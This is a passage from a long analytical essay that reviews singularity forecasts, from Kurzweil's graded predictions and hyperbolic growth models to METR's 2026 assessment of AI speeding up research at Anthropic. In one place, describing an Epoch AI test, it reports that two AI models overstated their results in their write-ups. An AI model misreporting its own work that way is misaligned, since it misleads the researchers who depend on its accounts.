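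Kurzweil predicted that people would use glasses that project images onto the retina, and he graded this as correct because the US Army and some companies had them. Critics called it false, presumably because hardly anyone wore such glasses. He has a better case here, because the book says only that such displays "are also used", and a few users are enough to make that true. But this reading makes the prediction much less impressive, since it requires only that a specialized product exist.

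Kurzweil tends to choose whichever reading of a prediction favors him, literal or loose. He defends the eyeglass prediction by its exact wording. But he also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009, and graded this as true while citing a forecast that one leading type would make up 6% of the chip market by 2015. Because he graded his own predictions, he could choose the favorable reading and had a reason to do so.

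The volunteers' figures have problems too. The volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading, and some may not have known about products already on sale. The way Armstrong split the text into statements also affected the score. The book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while most local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the failed prediction about highways earned half marks because local roads hadn't changed. Many of the 172 statements also depend on the same trend, so they aren't independent.

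Other reviewers' assessments were closer to the volunteers' than to Kurzweil's. The New Atlantis reports that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of the 2009 predictions wrong, including a prediction of continued economic expansion, which the financial crisis had interrupted. IEEE Spectrum questioned how original Kurzweil's best predictions were. In 1990 he predicted that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and shopping, but the French had been doing this since the 1980s through Minitel, a national system of home terminals.

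### What the grades say about the method

Leaving out undecided cases, one group of volunteers judged 48% of the 2009 predictions right, and the other judged 34% right. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke scored 44% and 47% on predictions made at least 30 years ahead, and neither claimed to have a law of technological progress. The grading rules differed, so these figures can't reliably rank the three men. But Kurzweil was predicting only ten years ahead, and many of his predictions were about computing, which other forecasters have found easier to predict than most fields. His record does not suggest that his method gives an unusual advantage.

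*Assessing Kurzweil* judges him more favorably, as "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". It argues that even 30% is much better than chance, because a specific prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. That argument is fair for the bolder predictions, but the study had no baseline. Measuring his skill would have required asking other well-informed people in 1999 what they expected.

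The lower score for 2019 is more damaging, since a law that governs long-run progress should be most useful over longer periods. The volunteers unanimously judged five of the statements false, all of them about virtual reality or similar technology, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images convincing enough to make people think the caller was in the room. Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil gets the direction right but the pace wrong, and that many of his 2009 predictions had come true by 2019. His 30-year forecasts from 1999 should come true in about 2059 if developments take twice as long as he expects, or in 2039 if they are always ten years late.

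AI may not fit either pattern. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that Kurzweil's predictions about software had done much better than those about hardware and biology, and that speech recognition and translation had improved greatly just before 2020. This fits poorly with the law of accelerating returns, because hardware was the area where he had curves to extend.

### The 2029 date now

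In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. They negotiated detailed rules, which should prevent most of the arguments that surround Kurzweil's other predictions.

For many years, most experts thought Kurzweil's date was far too early. By the end of 2024, however, the surveyed AI researchers had brought forward to 2042 the date by which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and some company leaders give dates for AGI around 2030 or earlier. Kurzweil's date is still earlier than the typical researcher's, but it is no longer extreme. These forecasts concern more demanding milestones than the Turing test, so they don't directly give the odds that he will win the bet.

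Kurzweil has argued that if a computer passes the Turing test in 2033, he will have lost the bet but his view of the future will still have been "essentially correct", because his critics expected it to take centuries or never happen. He is right that a four-year miss would favor his view over theirs, but he gave no probability for 2029 that anyone could score.

If he wins, it will be an impressive result for a prediction he has held since 1999, but it will support only part of his reasoning. Today's AI systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text, and nobody built them by reverse engineering the brain. Companies got the necessary computation partly because it became cheaper and partly by spending far more on it. Success in 2029 would therefore be only weak evidence that computing will double every five months in the 2030s, as his date for the singularity requires.

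## Growth curves that reach infinity at a date

A hyperbolic curve rises to infinity at a particular date, which the forecaster finds by fitting the curve to past data. The forecaster doesn't have to decide how much computing would amount to a singularity, as Kurzweil did. The best-known date of this kind, Friday, November 13, 2026, has now passed.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, started from the usual equation for a growing population, dN/dt = aN. Here N is the number of people and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists often assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different. They communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect its members better and grow faster:

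a = a₀N^(1/k), and therefore dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

The easiest way to solve this is to look at N^(−1/k). Its rate of change is −(1/k)N^(−1/k − 1) × dN/dt, which simplifies to −a₀/k, a constant. N^(−1/k) therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero at some date t₀, when N becomes infinite. Rearranging gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

If k is close to 1, the population doubles each time the number of years left until t₀ halves.

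Von Foerster and colleagues fitted this formula to 24 published estimates of world population, covering the time of Christ to 1958. They got t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with rounded population estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
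|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 34% |

### When the curve broke

The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date. But the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), thinks population fell behind the curve around 1993.

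But the assumption behind the formula had failed a generation earlier. The formula's growth rate is k/(t₀ − t), which has to rise every year. The economist David Roodman points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. The formula gave only 1.7% for 1968, so the population was then growing faster than the curve, and the curve took about 25 years to catch up. Anyone who checked only the population totals would have thought the forecast was on track until the 1990s.

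The failed assumption was that more people would always mean faster population growth. Roodman explains that for most of history, better ways of growing wheat or raising sheep ended up feeding more people. But in the last century or so, people in most of the world have had fewer children as they became richer. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

The formula would have failed before 2026 even without this change. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the world's population, so growth of 14% a year would require each of them to have more than one baby every two years. The formula's 34% for 2024 would require more than one a year. Von Foerster and colleagues could have done this calculation in 1960. They ran the formula backward and found that it put the first human about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any estimate of the age of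 the universe. They explained that the assumption about communication must break down in the distant past, but they didn't look for a similar limit in the near future.

### How far they meant it

The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, too wide to justify naming a specific day. Von Foerster and his coauthors chose a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday. Roodman takes the date as a joke, and the economist Javier Birchenall, quoted by IBTimes UK, calls the paper a provocative warning.

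Von Foerster and colleagues offered a projection, since their subtitle made the date conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Their main practical proposal was that societies should limit families to just over two children, through a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". Yet they also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately ten years". They were quite confident that technology would keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations, so that our descendants would not starve but be "squeezed to death". The condition soon disappeared when others retold the forecast. Two weeks later, Science News ran an article headlined *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

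Whether or not it was a joke, the forecast had most of the features that people look for in serious research. It used published data, an explicit equation and stated error margins, and it appeared in a leading journal. Von Foerster and colleagues also checked how stable the date was, and claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These features let anyone test the forecast and see exactly how it failed, but they couldn't guarantee that the old relationship between population and growth would continue. The error margin of 5.5 years covered only the uncertainty in fitting the curve, not the possibility that it was the wrong curve.

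### From people to output

Later researchers kept the idea of accelerating growth but gave it a firmer economic basis. Most of them use an equation of the form

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is population or economic output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, y reaches infinity at a finite date. In the 1960 paper B is 1/k, or about 1.01.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted an equation of this kind to population estimates going back a million years. His explanation was that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Better technology then produces more food, and population grows until living standards return to subsistence. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the article cited above, gives Kremer's estimate of B as 1.22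 on data up to 1960. Kremer allowed for the recent slowdown, so his work doesn't give a new doomsday date.

Kremer adapted his model from a 1988 model by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which population and technology also speed each other up. In Lee's version, growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. The two models give nearly the same account of history, so whether growth reaches infinity at a date depends on a mathematical choice that this account doesn't determine.

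In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson describes world output as a series of exponential modes rather than a single smooth curve. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and has doubled every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. This model fitted the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit better.

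Hanson then asked what would happen if the next mode resembled earlier ones. In his preferred version, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The range is narrow because he had only three earlier speed-ups to compare, and they happened to be of similar size. The timing is much less precise, with the next mode due in 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on the version of the model and the precedent. By 2004, the forecast was that it would arrive within about seventy years, as quoted by Econlib (2004).

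The years since 2000 offer a partial test. Output was then doubling about every 15 years. In Hanson's preferred version, this was the middle of a slow transition to doubling every 6.3 years, so growth should have sped up. But by Roodman's figures, the next doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, also shows that acceleration stopped, using a longer record. Starting in the year 0, successive doublings of world output took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next one took 20 years.

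Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted hyperbolic curves to population and output in 2001, wrote that singularities are not present in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". This is a sensible warning about where an equation stops working, but it makes a forecast very hard to disprove. For example, the worldwide fall in birth rates was a change of regime that came before the date in the 1960 paper, but it slowed growth, which is the opposite of what people usually mean by a singularity.

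### Roodman's range of dates

Earlier fits mostly produced a single date. Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted a probability for each date, so he added chance to the equation:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shocks

Here δ is a constant, usually negative, that accounts for things wearing out or getting lost. The shocks stand for events such as plagues and wars, and each one affects all later growth because a setback leaves a smaller economy to grow from. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of the twenty he plotted, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE.

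Starting from actual output in 2019, Roodman's model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. The 95% range of 16 years either way is the uncertainty about that median, not the range of dates on which the explosion could happen. The estimate also depends on the data used.

| Data | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 (preferred) | 2047 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 2060 |
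| World output from 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| Another economist's output estimates from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

The most informative comparison is between the first and fourth rows. Adding 19 years of data moved the median 16 years later, so the predicted explosion was only three years closer in 2019 than in 2000. Recent growth is also too slow. On a smooth curve with Roodman's preferred B of 0.55 and infinity in 2047, output should now be growing by almost 9% a year, but it has recently grown by about 3%.

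Roodman found the mismatch himself. He fitted the model to the data before each date and calculated the next observation's percentile among the simulated outcomes. If the model were right, these percentiles would be scattered at random. Instead, output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. Under the model, the chance that output will never explode is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but that figure is valid only if the model is correct, and his test is good evidence that it isn't.

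Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he argues that the equation shouldn't be dismissed, because it follows from standard growth theory once technology depends on investment. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labor, capital and skill, and technology makes each unit twice as productive. Four times as much can then be invested, which adds four units to each, raising them from two to six. Output rises ninefold, to 36. Economists usually avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate regardless of investment.

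That is a strong argument that accelerating growth is possible, but it doesn't give a date, because small changes to the model can produce a completely different future. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concludes that the long-run path is unstable and could lead to explosive growth, most plausibly through AI, or to disaster.

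### Can anyone measure growth in 5000 BCE?

Hyperbolic curves are persuasive in large part because they cover such long periods. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) says that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have plotted past growth and predicted infinity around the early 21st century. That claim depends on how fast the ancient Egyptian economy was growing, which nobody knows.

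In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Other estimates partly reflect researchers' ideas about how populations grow, so fitting a theory of growth to them is partly circular. Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes plain exponential growth. He thinks the evidence fits a one-off acceleration around the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a trend thousands of years old.

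Christiano and Roodman replied in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very unreliable, but argued that growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, far more than anyone believes. But if population only doubled by 1500, the multiple falls to about 100, which Christiano called much more plausible.

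He also objected that a theory of separate revolutions has more adjustable parts, and that a sequence of steady exponentials fits the data after 1500 badly. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like a neat sum of exponentials. Roodman's main point was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, even though any value above zero leads to infinity. Garfinkel's range for B includes values well above zero, so it neither rules out nor establishes a hyperbola.

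Garfinkel seems right about the data, and his critics conceded a good deal. Roodman said he was open to growth having come in bursts, and Christiano described his own conclusion from history as "maybe, maybe not". Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, still considers accelerating growth a reasonable though ambiguous fit. This leaves a weaker claim, that growth has sped up greatly at least once and could do so again. A report for Open Philanthropy makes the same argument from ignorance, that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another increase. That is a good reason not to put the chance of another increase at zero, but it can't support a date such as 2047.

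### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus asks what the economy should look like if a singularity is approaching, then checks this against the statistics. By singularity he means a large, lasting jump in economic growth, not growth that literally becomes infinite.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post by Hanson on Overcoming Bias, describes one of his simulations, in which information technology improves by 10% a year and firms can replace workers with it fairly easily. As the technology gets cheaper, firms use more of it, and the owners of capital receive a growing share of national income. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

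The model predicts six signs of an approaching singularity. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on an online forum, lists two of them, accelerating productivity growth and a capital share of income that rises toward 100%. Productivity growth has been slowing instead. By Hanson's count, the data contradict four of the six signs. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity is unlikely before 2100.

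A more recent study, *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026), strengthens the result on productivity. It finds that productivity across many countries and periods rises by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% fifty years later. Growth of this kind is slower than exponential and doesn't accelerate toward infinity.

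These tests are good evidence that the whole economy has not begun a gradual climb toward a singularity. They are much weaker evidence about what will happen by 2100, because a new kind of growth can stay too small to show up in national statistics until late. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. At first it adds only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, less than the usual error in the figures. Seven years later it would be about a tenth of the economy and would add roughly ten points a year. Nordhaus's tests might therefore give only a few years' warning.

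## Models of AI progress and of AI speeding up its own development

If AI starts to speed up its own development, the effect should appear inside AI companies well before it appears in national productivity figures. Some forecasters therefore model AI progress directly. Ajeya Cotra compared the computation needed to train AI with the computation that brains perform. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and the AI Futures Project models how much AI speeds up AI research.

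### Training computation and the brain

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when someone could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her model, usually called Bio Anchors, first estimates how much computation this training would have taken with 2020 algorithms.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra used biological comparisons. She assumed that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, which makes 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life, or about a billion seconds. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She added four comparisons based on how large a brain-like network might have to be and how much training it would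 need. She weighted the six by how plausible she found them and assigned a 10% probability to none of them being enough.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached a ceiling. The probability for a given year is the weighted share of estimates for which someone could afford the required computation by then. This probability reached 50% around 2050.

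Under these assumptions, affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.5-fold a year before the ceiling, so each extra factor of ten takes about 2.6 years. The lowest and highest comparisons differ by 17 factors of ten, or 44 years at that pace, so the date depends heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose by judgment. But readers could see where she used judgment and substitute their own.

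In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, found that the model had been right about the importance of scaling up computation, and attributed its late date mainly to algorithms improving much faster than Cotra had assumed. Later estimates for language models suggest that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. With that rate in the model, a requirement ten orders of magnitude away would come within reach after 14 years instead of 26, so this one input could account for more than a decade of error.

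### The length of task AI can complete

To measure time horizons, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system it fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. METR then plots horizons against release dates, and anyone can extend the trend:

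time to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length / current length)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, would take another 5.1 doublings. In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and at that rate 5.1 doublings would take 36 months. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months, which shortens the projection to 22 months. With the 3.5-month doubling time that *METR Time Horizons* gives for recent models, it would be 18 months.

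The success rate matters just as much. At 80%, Opus 4.5's horizon was only 27 minutes and would have to double 8.5 times to reach a working month. The same forecaster could predict that AI will complete month-long tasks in 18 months or in five years, depending on the success rate and doubling time used.

An error in the current horizon matters less. METR's upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which it attributed to limited test data. If that were the true figure, the date would be only about seven months earlier at the fastest doubling rate.

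None of these numbers measures what an AI with a one-month horizon could do outside the test. Extending the trend also assumes that the drivers of progress will continue at the same pace. If AI begins to do AI research, that assumption fails, and the forecaster needs to model how progress in AI feeds back into the research.

### When AI does the research

A simple model of research progress is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

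A is the quality of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work it gets out of a given computer. R is research effort, c is a constant, λ is how much extra effort helps, and β is how quickly progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, R is constant and growth slows as A rises.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that better software means proportionally more research effort. Setting R equal to A gives

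growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Ord uses this equation for intelligence explosions, where his r is 1 + λ − β, and Roodman's model of world output has a similar structure. Each doubling of A takes less time than the last only if λ is larger than β. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| λ | β | Successive doublings (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Infinite after 41 months |
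| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1 | 1.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | Growth fades |

Researchers also need computers to run experiments, and software can't directly supply more chips. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies the labor while the computing power available for research stays fixed, λ is in effect 0.55. With β at 0.5, each doubling is then only 3% shorter than the last, compared with 29% in the first row of the table, so progress barely accelerates even though AI does all the research.

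Nobody has measured λ or β well enough to settle whether the loop will accelerate at all, so forecasters who agree about today's AI can still disagree about this.

### *AI 2027* and its critics

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent around the end of that year. Todd notes that the scenario showed the single most likely course of events, and that its authors' median dates were later.

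The scenario came with models meant to support its dates. One extrapolated METR's time horizons to the length its authors thought a superhuman programmer would need, and allowed for AI speeding up the research before then.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique. Much of it concerned an option in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, all the doublings take a total of 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in five years, whether it is now an hour or a second. titotal found that changing the starting horizon hardly affected the date, that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that a graph the authors had circulated did not show the curve their model used. titotal considered rough models acceptable but objected to people presenting them as rigorous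 research.

The authors accepted and corrected several of the specific errors. They defended the upward bend by arguing that an AI able to do everything people can do has no limit on the length of the tasks it can complete, so the horizon must become infinite if AGI arrives. This is a reasonable argument for a bend at some point, but it doesn't support the 10% figure or give a date. titotal seems to have been right that the forecast depended more on the authors' assumption about the curve's shape than on METR's data. To their credit, the authors had published enough for a stranger to find this out.

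The AI Futures Model replaced the earlier model in December 2025. It treats coding separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mainly because its authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Todd cites the group's own estimate that events had moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. If that pace continued, AI would overtake the best programmers between about May 2027 and January 2028. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, in which the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

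Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, which is fair on these figures. But the 70–90% is the authors' assessment of their own work. A forecaster could also have got most of 2025 and 2026 right by expecting fast progress to continue, without believing in an intelligence explosion, because the scenario's most distinctive claims are about 2027.

### METR's study of Anthropic

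The best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and some of the team disagreed with it.

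METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period. It included unreleased models, dating each from when most employees got access to it. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that people who saw only public models could reasonably have missed the acceleration.

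The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, estimates range from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

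Including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were. In the second case, the low baseline would account for part of the apparent acceleration.

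METR also reviewed data on staffing, computing power and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. The result went against METR's earlier expectation that diminishing returns would make a clear acceleration unlikely.

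### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of removed material as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

METR published its estimates of the benchmark trend under different assumptions, so readers can still debate the trend. Because of the redactions, though, they can't check METR's conclusions about what caused the acceleration or what might stop it. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study as it learned more. The redactions cover much of what a modeler would need, because whether the feedback accelerates or fades depends on how quickly ideas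 get harder to find and how much computing power limits experiments.

Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help other companies go faster. The second reason is somewhat persuasive if acceleration is dangerous, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgment, as METR acknowledges.

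There are some grounds for trusting that judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free and depends on AI companies for future access. It also contradicted Anthropic. In August the company said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was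 low.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. This is the least certain of its main numbers, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI contributing to its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had invented. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above trend in spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the company might have been catching up with its competitors or used an unusually large amount of training compute. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but catching up remains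 a possible explanation.

Tadepalli argues that METR overlooked the compute used for experiments, as distinct from the compute used to train the final model. If AI lets researchers test twice as many ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy twice as much compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling both labor and compute doubles progress, and 45% of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. One could give AI some credit for the extra compute, since the company bought it because of AI. But Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for forecasting an intelligence explosion, because a feedback loop that needs ever more chips can run only as fast as someone supplies them.

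Staff surveys are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up its own development. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticized another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

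People can be badly wrong about their own productivity. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up, METR (2026) judged that AI probably speeds programmers up more now, but could not say by how much, partly because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

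Output is easier to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the eightfold increase still implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated the speed-up for research engineers at only about 1.6 times.

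Greenblatt's equation helps compare these figures with METR's. If the compute for experiments stays fixed, making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes progress only 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress through AI labor alone would require making them about 3.5 times as productive. People at Anthropic spoke of a fourfold gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely if it meant that AI was as useful as having everyone do all their work four times faster. Either productivity has risen a lot since then, or other inputs have contributed more than METR thinks.

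### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One recent model had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment.

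The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This statement and the earlier one can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress slows unless research effort grows, and AI may be supplying the growth that keeps the trend steady. AI could then matter a great deal at Google DeepMind without yet causing progress to accelerate. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index that the company tracks over time, though outsiders can't check either.

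The difference between the two companies could be real, since Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or it could arise because each company uses its own index and baseline. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers' models lies between the two companies' accounts.

Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. In July, Kirgis and colleagues had reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*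 (2026) that AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but that the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

These tests are consistent with METR's finding that AI was mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. AI that writes code quickly can double a laboratory's pace even if it has few good ideas. But the tests count against extrapolating the speed-up to the point where AI replaces the researchers, because AI would then have to choose the ideas as well. Epoch AI tested only one method and a few models, so its results can't show how quickly this weakness will disappear.

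### Back to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project returned to its earlier forecast of 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that all of them now expect it during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

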